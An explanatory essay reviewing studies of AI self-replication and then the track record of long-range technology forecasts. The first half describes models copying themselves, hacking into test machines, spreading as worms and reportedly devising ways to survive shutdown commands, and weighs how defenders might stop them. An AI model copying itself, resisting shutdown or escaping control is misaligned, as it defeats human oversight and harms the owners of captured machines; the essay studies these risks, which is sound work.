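In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, could copy themselves on a computer they already had access to. One model started a separate working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and the other did so in nine. The team announced that AI had crossed a "red line".

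Ten trials are enough to show that copying is possible, but too few to measure precisely how often it works. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 24% to 76% for one model and 60% to 98% for the other. Because these intervals overlap, the trials don't establish which model was better.

A second Fudan paper, from 2025, reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, note that one fairly small model succeeded 70% of the time but had direct access to the target computer. The 2024 paper also reported that models could use copying to avoid being shut down, and the 2025 paper reported that some devised ways to survive a shutdown command. Neither Fudan paper tested whether a model could obtain a computer.

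The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a wider range of skills in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of separate tasks on obtaining resources, copying a model's files, setting up copies and keeping access to computers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep their access. AISI did not claim that a model able to do every task could carry out the whole process of copying itself.

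The scoring was also generous. The best-known result is that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)^10

This reaches 50% when p is only 6.7%, so a model that fails 14 times out of 15 could get a respectable-looking score. This may be the right measure for an AI that can retry freely, but it's a poor one if a single failure would alert somebody.

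### From one computer to another

In a study published in May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade were the first to test the whole sequence, in which a model had to break into a second computer and leave a working AI model there.

| Model | Runs | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
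| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The published rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for open-weight models, because people can train the refusals out of them. For other models, the last column better reflects what an ordinary user would see.

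Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Outsiders don't have the files for Claude or GPT, so those models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude succeeded 81% of the time, but the Qwen model it installed has a success rate nearer 19%, whereas a replicator is supposed to pass on its own ability to copy.

Copies of Qwen3.5-122B could make further copies, though the success rate fell from 19% to 9% and then to 6% over three generations. Each generation faced a different target, so the fall doesn't show that the copies were getting worse. With only one attempt per generation, the chance of all three succeeding would be about one in a thousand. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B passed through four computers on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction, before the researchers stopped it.

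The study measured copying and a small part of obtaining resources. Each target had no defences and one easily exploited weakness, and the researchers told the model where to find it. Air and colleagues think the hardest step outside a laboratory would probably be finding computers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough. They did not test that step or whether the copies could survive an attempt to remove them.

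Still, the improvement is hard to dismiss. One expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said the trajectory was the "genuinely new" part. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Opus 4.

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, reported a harder test of obtaining resources. They built a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, and had an open-weight model choose its attacks. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for a week each time. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. (They also say it exploited 73.8% of the network. But 23.1 is 70% of 33, and the higher figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm found.)

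The worm ran its model on computers it had captured, and smaller devices relied on those computers to run the model for them. It therefore supplied its own computing power, but only while the network stayed switched on. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no way to hide and had nobody hunt for it, so the experiment is no evidence of whether it could keep running if people tried to remove it. The network was also full of known types of weakness, although the researchers chose ones that are common in real companies.

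### Anthropic's television boxes

Large models need data-centre chips, which limits where they can spread. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 12, 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether smaller models could spread through cheap household devices instead. They concluded that such models may be months away from being capable enough to do this. They ran several experiments, all testing copying or some part of it.

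In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) had to get an AI model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. It installed a different model rather than a copy of itself, according to a Chinese account of the work, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026).

Small models also did better when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A population of copies could therefore improve without any change to the model.

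Another experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model among them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes. If making a copy required 100,000 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, the copy would take about three days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect such a replicator to double over days.

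The main experiment used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. The task was to find the other machines, get an AI model running on each and continue from there. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

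Two features of the design make this result less impressive. The devices had an opening that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices, so it directed everything from a separate server. The model that spread had only 8 billion parameters. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, whereas Zhou and Freeman consider the lack of a central point to shut down the most dangerous feature of a household replicator.

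They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate, but they call this a rough estimate. Even if the forecast is right, a small model would still have to work on devices that people hadn't left open and run fast enough on the hardware it captured.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had been instructed to spread, and that the machines were unsecured. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still did not support the headline. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

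Kurtzer is right that no model copied itself from device to device, and the post largely concedes this by listing the same limits. His complaint about the instructions is weaker, because a criminal could give a model the same ones. For deliberate misuse, it hardly matters that the model wouldn't have thought of spreading by itself.

The evidence is mixed on whether an AI would try to escape on its own initiative. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when put under pressure in their work. But AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as models' success rate on self-copying tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

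### How far the 2030 question has been answered

The question's first requirement, detailed and workable plans for copying without direct human help, looks close to being met. Open-weight models have already copied themselves this way. For the leading closed models, a complete plan would also have to include obtaining their own files, a step the 2026 tests left out.

Tests have perhaps half demonstrated that AI systems can obtain resources. Guan and colleagues' worm captured the computing power it ran on, and RepliBench found models competent at dealing with companies that rent out computing power. None of the 2026 tests required a model to earn money and pay its own bills, as a system that didn't steal would have to.

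There is little evidence that AI models can avoid deactivation. The Fudan papers reported that models could get round a shutdown command, but outlasting people who are searching for every copy is much harder. RepliBench found in 2025 that models were weak at keeping access to computers, and the 2026 experiments had no defenders. Some of the concerned participants expected avoiding deactivation to be the hardest of the three abilities, and so far they seem to be right.

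None of these studies reports that leading models have all three abilities. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." In early December 2026, it was unclear whether METR or a similar group had reached the required conclusion elsewhere. Companies now have less reason to test for autonomous replication, because Anthropic has dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards and OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. Even so, the sceptics' median of 1% looks too low, because four years remain and much of the question has already been answered.

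### What a laboratory copy leaves open

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one successor, on average, before it is lost. Suppose a copy finds m suitable computers in that time and succeeds on each with probability p. The average number of successors is

R = m × p

At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, each copy would have to find at least four suitable computers for the population to grow. At the 6% success rate of the third generation in Palisade's test, it would have to find at least 17. The experiments measured the success rate, p, on easy targets. The number of suitable computers each copy finds, m, depends on how many vulnerable computers exist and how quickly people respond.

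Small differences in m decide whether the number of copies grows or shrinks. If p is 6% and each copy finds 20 computers, m is 1.2, and a thousand copies become about 6,200 after ten generations. If defenders act fast enough to halve the number of computers each copy finds, m falls to 0.6 and about six copies are left.

Air and colleagues doubt that defenders could react quickly enough. In their tests, a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. But the ten-day figure describes ordinary intrusions, many of them quiet. A worm that spread to thousands of companies would attract attention much sooner, and victims could warn everyone else. People have stopped worms in the past by fixing the few weaknesses each one used. Guan and colleagues warn that this may not stop an AI that can switch to other weaknesses, though they also suggest using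 a similar system to find and fix those weaknesses first.

A copy that doesn't steal has to pay for its own computing. Renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $730 to $1,460 a month. The copy would have to earn more than that by selling its work, even though customers could get the same work directly from the free model. Fraud might pay better, but it would also give banks and police a reason to trace the money.

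Stolen household devices incur no rent, but they provide very little computing power. If the number of 15-box groups doubled every three days and nobody intervened, one group would grow to two million boxes in about 51 days. According to the estimate in 量子位's account, those boxes would together be as powerful as about 40 high-end data-centre chips. Renting those chips would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. Such a population would be hard to eradicate, but it would compete poorly with even one modest data centre.

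Any such population also has very low closure. When a television box breaks, its owner decides what replaces it. Defenders get newer models every few months, while a copied model stays as capable as it was unless it can find and install a better one.

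## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Laboratory tests show what AI models can do now, but most forecasts about replicators concern machines that nobody has built. The accuracy of past long-range forecasts is one guide to how far to trust these.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

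Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 100%, it is 0.30. A single score depends mostly on luck, so a fair comparison needs many forecasts.

The sceptics gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the concerned participants gave 20%. It will be hard to tell which group was right. If no catastrophe happens, the sceptics' Brier score will be almost zero and the concerned group's will be 0.04, where lower is better. If one does happen, the scores will be 0.998 and 0.64, but there may be no one alive to calculate them.

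Waiting a few years helps very little. Suppose the risk is the same every year, at r. The chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is then

(1 − r)^T

A 20% risk over the 77 years from 2023, when the groups made their forecasts, to 2100 is about 0.29% a year, and a 0.12% risk is about 0.0016% a year. At those rates, the probability of seven years without the forecast event is 98.0% if the concerned group is right and 99.99% if the sceptics are. The second probability is only about 2% higher than the first, so seven such years are weak evidence for the sceptics' forecast. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would, after those seven years, give the sceptics a 50.5% chance of being right.

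Even if the whole century were quiet, the ratio would rise only to 1.25 by 2100, which would move the same person from 50% to 55.5%. If the concerned group expects most of the danger in the 2040s, quiet years before then are even weaker evidence.

### Old forecasts of new technology

Researchers have checked old forecasts whose target dates have passed. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" meant a chance of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

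The 1967 forecasts were much more accurate for computers and communications, where Albright, who ran the evaluation, reports that about 80% were correct, compared with below about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to computing's steady trends of falling cost and rising capability, which were already established in 1967 and which forecasters could extend. AI models and robots have similar trends today, but physical replicators that make all their own parts do not, because nobody has built one.

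A larger study, which came from work for the US Department of Defense, examined 300 technology forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

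Fye and colleagues also found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to have happened at some point, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. They concluded that experts are good at judging whether something will happen. This fits the record of exploratory engineers such as Tsiolkovsky, who showed that rockets could reach space but didn't predict when one would. However, the experts' success rate may have been higher because they chose safer events.

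The foundation Open Philanthropy funded a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) collected 769 of them from 16 documents, including reports by the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. Mullins's team could check 435 and used 423 in the statistics. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Every method did better than uninformed guessing. The team could not find a formula that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

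Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. She counted a forecast as successful if its error in timing was no more than 30% of the predicted time span. A ten-year forecast could therefore be wrong by three years and still succeed, while a 2026 forecast that the first self-replicating factory would appear in 2076 would succeed if it appeared at any time from 2061 to 2091. Equal success rates therefore mean that the errors, measured in years, grew with the time span.

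Luke Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, thought nobody should draw major conclusions from it. In his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he explains that the study treated nearly every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, NASA forecast which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. The forecast was correct, but the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Some forecasts, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, do not predict a first occurrence.

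Muehlhauser concluded more broadly that old forecasts can teach us very little. Many are too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Depending on how that phrase is read, a chess computer might count, or no machine built by then might. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, so a 50% success rate could mean either good judgement or gross overconfidence. There is also usually no baseline to compare the results with, such as a simple extension of past trends, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

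Forecasts of self-replicating machines often have the same faults. Joy's statement that assemblers were "quite likely" within 20 years gave a deadline but no probability, so we can't measure how wrong he was. Etzler's promise of a life without work within ten years was clearer, but it did not come true.

### Famous futurists

Two people looked at famous futurists in 2022 and came to opposite conclusions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) discussed the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought Asimov did best, Clarke had a similar hit rate but less impressive successes, and Heinlein's predictions were not very good. He concluded that the three writers weren't infallible, but "they weren't blindly casting about either".

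The programmer Dan Luu graded a longer list of futurists and was much harsher. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3%. He could not score some of the others. John Naisbitt, who predicted trends by analysing newspapers, was too vague, although Luu thought Naisbitt's overall picture was better than almost anyone else's on the list. The predictions of Gerard O'Neill, a physicist known for his space colony designs, were mostly too far in the future. According to Linch (2022), who shared Luu's essay on a forum, Luu considered the record of futurists quite bad overall and took it as evidence against present-day attempts to predict the distant future.

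The disagreement is partly about which futurists to count, since a list with Asimov on it will look better than one with Kaku, and partly about what a good score would be. Karnofsky admitted on his blog, Cold Takes, that there is no clear numerical standard for "fine", so readers have to judge how hard the predictions were. Being right half the time is a good record if the predictions were about surprising inventions, but not if they were about whether existing trends would continue.

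Accuracy scores also depend on who does the grading. The futurist who writes the blog Hinesight reported that he, his colleagues and the editor Ed Cornish had been about 67% accurate, and that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for himself, with only 3% wrong. Outsiders rarely give scores that high. These percentages can't be compared directly because the graders used different questions and standards.

Epoch AI agreed with Karnofsky in 2026, writing that the record "really doesn't look so bad". It cited the record to defend exploratory engineering, and argued that showing how someone could build a technology is easier than predicting when someone will. That distinction is sound, but these gradings mix the two tasks, so they support it only weakly.

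### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on long-range probability forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Muehlhauser found that experts' accuracy in Tetlock's earlier work fell less over time than the work's reputation suggests. By Tetlock's measure, experts predicted roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and roughly 13% over longer periods, usually three to five years. The work is often said to show that experts do little better than chance after five years.

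A few of the experts had also answered questions about the next 25 years, and by 2022 the answers were known. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged which countries' borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores, with specialists in each topic counted as experts.

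| Topic and horizon | Always predict no change | Always give the true base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
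| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The people in the last two columns did well, given that nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the true base rate for the years ahead. On nuclear weapons, experts gave an average 25-year probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no difference to accuracy.

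This is evidence that some forecasts 25 years ahead are useful, but it comes from very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, had chosen things that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

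Self-replicating machines are harder to forecast than nuclear proliferation. In 1997 a forecaster could study North Korea's reactors and the history of other weapons programmes. Self-replicating machines don't exist, so they have no such history to study, and their effects might not be slow.

The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war are a closer comparison, because nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. The proliferation experts gave lower chances than the others for the next 10 years (5% against 13%) and the next 25 (11% against 18%). No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better. But the experts and the others hardly differed about the next 50 years (29% and 30%) or the next 100 (40% and 42%), so the experts' better record so far doesn't help in choosing a forecast for 2097.

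The experts' good Brier score also depended on luck. If someone had used a nuclear weapon in combat before 2007, the experts would have averaged 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend the *logarithmic score* for rare disasters, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 0.12% chance, another gives it a 0.0001% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.998 and 1.000. Their logarithmic scores are 6.7 and 13.8, so logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes the second person for being so sure. It is therefore a better incentive for people who forecast extinction, though they still have to wait for the event.

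### How the 2022 tournament has turned out

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on the 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that already had answers. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

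| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the superforecasters' average Brier score on these four questions is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But the four results aren't independent, because a single mistake, such as expecting language models to improve more slowly than they did, would be enough to get all of them wrong.

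Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The experts were more optimistic about new technology, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

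Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

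Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-run risks, including the risk from AI, so these results don't settle the argument about extinction. The superforecasters' skill at forecasting gives no special support to their low estimate of AI risk, and their mistakes about AI progress don't refute it. The sceptics in the 2023 project thought the risk was low even though they expected very capable AI this century, and no mathematics benchmark can test their reasons.

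More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Ways to avoid the wait

Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, so researchers have looked for other ways to tell good long-range forecasts from bad ones. The most direct is to score people on nearer events that they consider relevant. On the 2030 question about AI self-copying, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance of a yes and the median concerned participant gave 25%, so a yes would favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1. A no would favour the sceptics' forecast by 32% (0.99/0.75), compared with only 2% from seven quiet years.

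Accurate forecasts of self-replication are relevant to extinction only if the people who make them also tend to be right about its consequences. The tournament's early questions showed no such connection, but its 2030 questions, which are closer to the danger, might.

Another method is to pay people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, as the tournament did. Researchers can pay them immediately, which gives them a reason to study the arguments and take extreme probabilities seriously. This method can identify forecasters who haven't done the work, but not mistakes that everyone shares. Someone who correctly guessed in 2022 that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 would have earned a bonus for a very bad forecast. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* similarly criticizes the tournament's long-range answers, which "read more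 like opinion polls". That criticism seems right for any forecast tested only by agreement with other people.

Researchers can also check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years can't be lower than the chance within ten. Someone who estimates a constant 1% risk each year should give 63% for a century, because 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. Averaging the yearly risks would wrongly give 1%, and adding them would wrongly give 100%.

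Tetlock and colleagues ran this check on their own data. If the risk is steady, a forecaster who gave a 20% chance for five years should have given 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. Forecasts differed from the figures given by this formula by about eight percentage points on average, and most people who began at 10% or more raised their estimates too little. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate. This suggests that consistency and accuracy may go together, but the evidence is weak because there were so few experts.

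A set of forecasts can fail a consistency check without being mistaken, because the yearly risk may rise or fall over time. Passing the check doesn't prove accuracy either, since the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% can each belong to a consistent set of forecasts.

Conditional questions can show which parts of each forecaster's reasoning were right. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thought the country had a 20% chance of surviving that long and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other reversed these probabilities. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so each forecaster was right about one question and wrong about the other. Their Brier scores for the 18% forecast would be the same and would not show this difference.

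In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the groups' medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement about faster progress was therefore about whether AI would reach that level.

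The same method didn't succeed with the consequences. The experts gave a median chance of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they supposed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but this didn't close the gap. The superforecasters doubted that even very capable AI could overcome the physical and technical obstacles so quickly, and some expected people to intervene.

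These figures are only suggestive, because there were just 18 participants and they may have understood the questions differently. Researchers also can't score a conditional forecast, such as one about what AI would do at a given level, unless the condition comes true.

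## How reasoning style and bias shape these forecasts

Forecasters who see the same evidence about AI can reach very different conclusions, partly because they trust different kinds of argument. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed this in a 2023 project with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside machines cleverer than they are.

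### Two starting points

The sceptics expected slow change. They argued that new technology takes longer to develop and adopt than its inventors expect, that people act against dangers as they appear, and that events in a complicated world rarely follow a theory. Humanity's long survival partly supports them. If natural disasters had posed even a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance of surviving 3,000 centuries would have been about one in 12 trillion. But none of those centuries had self-replicating machines, so the record shows only that natural risks are low.

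The concerned group began with what happened to other species when humans spread around the world. Large mammals died out on most continents. Unlike comparisons with the Industrial Revolution, this one at least involves a large gap in intelligence.

One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, replied that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to hunt down every last one. This is a good answer to the idea that a cleverer species always wants to exterminate the others, but a weaker one to the worry that AI would use up the land and materials people need, since humans have wiped out many animals without meaning to. But many species have survived us, and one concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often species died out once humans appeared.

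The comparison is also weak because early humans could feed themselves and raise children without help from the mammals they displaced, while AI systems still depend on people for chips and electricity. It will become more convincing if machines approach full closure.

A forecaster who isn't sure which starting point is right can give some weight to both. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that the concerned group's way of reasoning is correct. Averaging the two groups' final forecasts with those weights gives

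0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%

A sceptic at the group's median who gave 10% weight to the concerned participants' view would raise their forecast almost 18-fold. A concerned participant who gave the sceptics' view the same weight would only go from 20% to 18%. Forecasters therefore need great confidence in their method, as well as in the facts, to justify a very low forecast.

### Long arguments

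Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was about how many steps a catastrophe would require. If an argument has n independent steps and each has a probability p of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

p^n

If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 35%. At 80% each, the chance is 11%. The argument is therefore probably wrong somewhere, even though every step sounds likely. Stella, a member of the concerned group, accepted that long arguments often turn out to be wrong when they use vague terms such as "intelligence" and have no direct evidence.

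Multiplying can also give an answer that is much too low, because the steps may be correlated. Suppose engineers must overcome ten obstacles to build a self-replicating factory, and a forecaster gives them an 80% chance with each. The forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to turn out brilliant at engineering, which would make each chance 98%, or mediocre, which would make each 62%. The average is still 80%, but the chance of overcoming all ten obstacles is

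0.5 × 0.98^10 + 0.5 × 0.62^10 = 0.41

That is nearly four times the 11% from simple multiplication. To avoid this mistake, forecasters should estimate the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened.

People may also be reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. If each of ten steps really has a 99% chance, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each step 90% will arrive at 35%. Splitting an argument into more steps makes the underestimate larger. Wesley, another concerned participant, used only three steps: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

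Several routes may also lead to the same outcome. If there are three independent routes, each with ten steps at 80%, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.107)^3 = 0.29

A forecaster who examined only one route would estimate a probability of 11%. But real routes usually share some steps, and if every route needs machines that can make chips, the outcome can't be more likely than such machines being built.

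Teshi, also in the concerned group, pointed out that the same arithmetic works in reverse. Sceptics tend to ask what must go wrong for humanity to die out ("default-success", in Teshi's terms), while concerned people tend to ask what must go right for humanity to survive ("default-failure"). If survival requires ten independent things to go right, and each has a 90% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 65%.

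The better default assumption about replicators depends on their stage of development. While people are still trying to build one, a single missing part can stop it from copying itself, so it makes sense to multiply the probabilities of completing each step. If self-sustaining machines were already spreading against people's wishes, disaster would be a more reasonable default. Even then, people might have several ways to stop the machines, and one might be enough.

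### Vivid stories

A detailed story can make an outcome seem too likely. Adding a detail can never make a scenario more probable, because A happens every time A and B both happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

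The invasion was a possible reason for the outcome that people in the first group may not have thought of. Stories can therefore help forecasters see routes to an outcome that they had missed, as long as the forecasters then raise their probability for the outcome to at least that of the story.

Fiction is a less reliable guide. Avin (2024) notes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that writers have to entertain, and that robots are easier to portray than algorithms or networks. Popular stories can therefore anchor people to extreme or implausible futures. For example, grey goo is more dramatic than an AI agent copying 50 kilobytes of text to a rented server, but the agent is much closer to existing technology.

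### Misjudging exponential growth

Most people badly underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by intuition. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed this in 1975 by asking people to continue series of growing numbers. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a simple model fits the answers. Where the true growth was e^(bx), people's answers followed

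α × e^(βbx)

with α at 1 or slightly above and β typically below 0.2. In effect, people used less than a fifth of the true exponent. If machines double every year, someone with a β of 0.2 would expect one machine to become about four after ten years, when the correct number is 1,024.

The wording of the question makes a large difference to people's forecasts. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, about 230 people estimated how far a disease would spread in 30 days from just under 1,000 cases. Half were told the daily growth rate and half the doubling time. The table gives their median answers.

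| Question | Given the growth rate | Given the doubling time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases if growth is slow (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 5,000 | 15,000 | 13,000 |
| Cases if growth is fast (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 15,000 | 256,000 | 1 million |
| Cases avoided by changing fast growth to slow | 8,600 | 82,000 | 985,000 |

Doubling times are the better way to describe replicators to the public, but they don't remove the bias. The last row also suggests that people would greatly underestimate the benefit of slowing replicators down. Even when given doubling times, the median participant estimated less than a tenth of the actual benefit.

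Living through exponential growth doesn't seem to remove the bias either. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people estimated the number of cases on each of five recent days in March 2020 and underestimated the growth by 46%.

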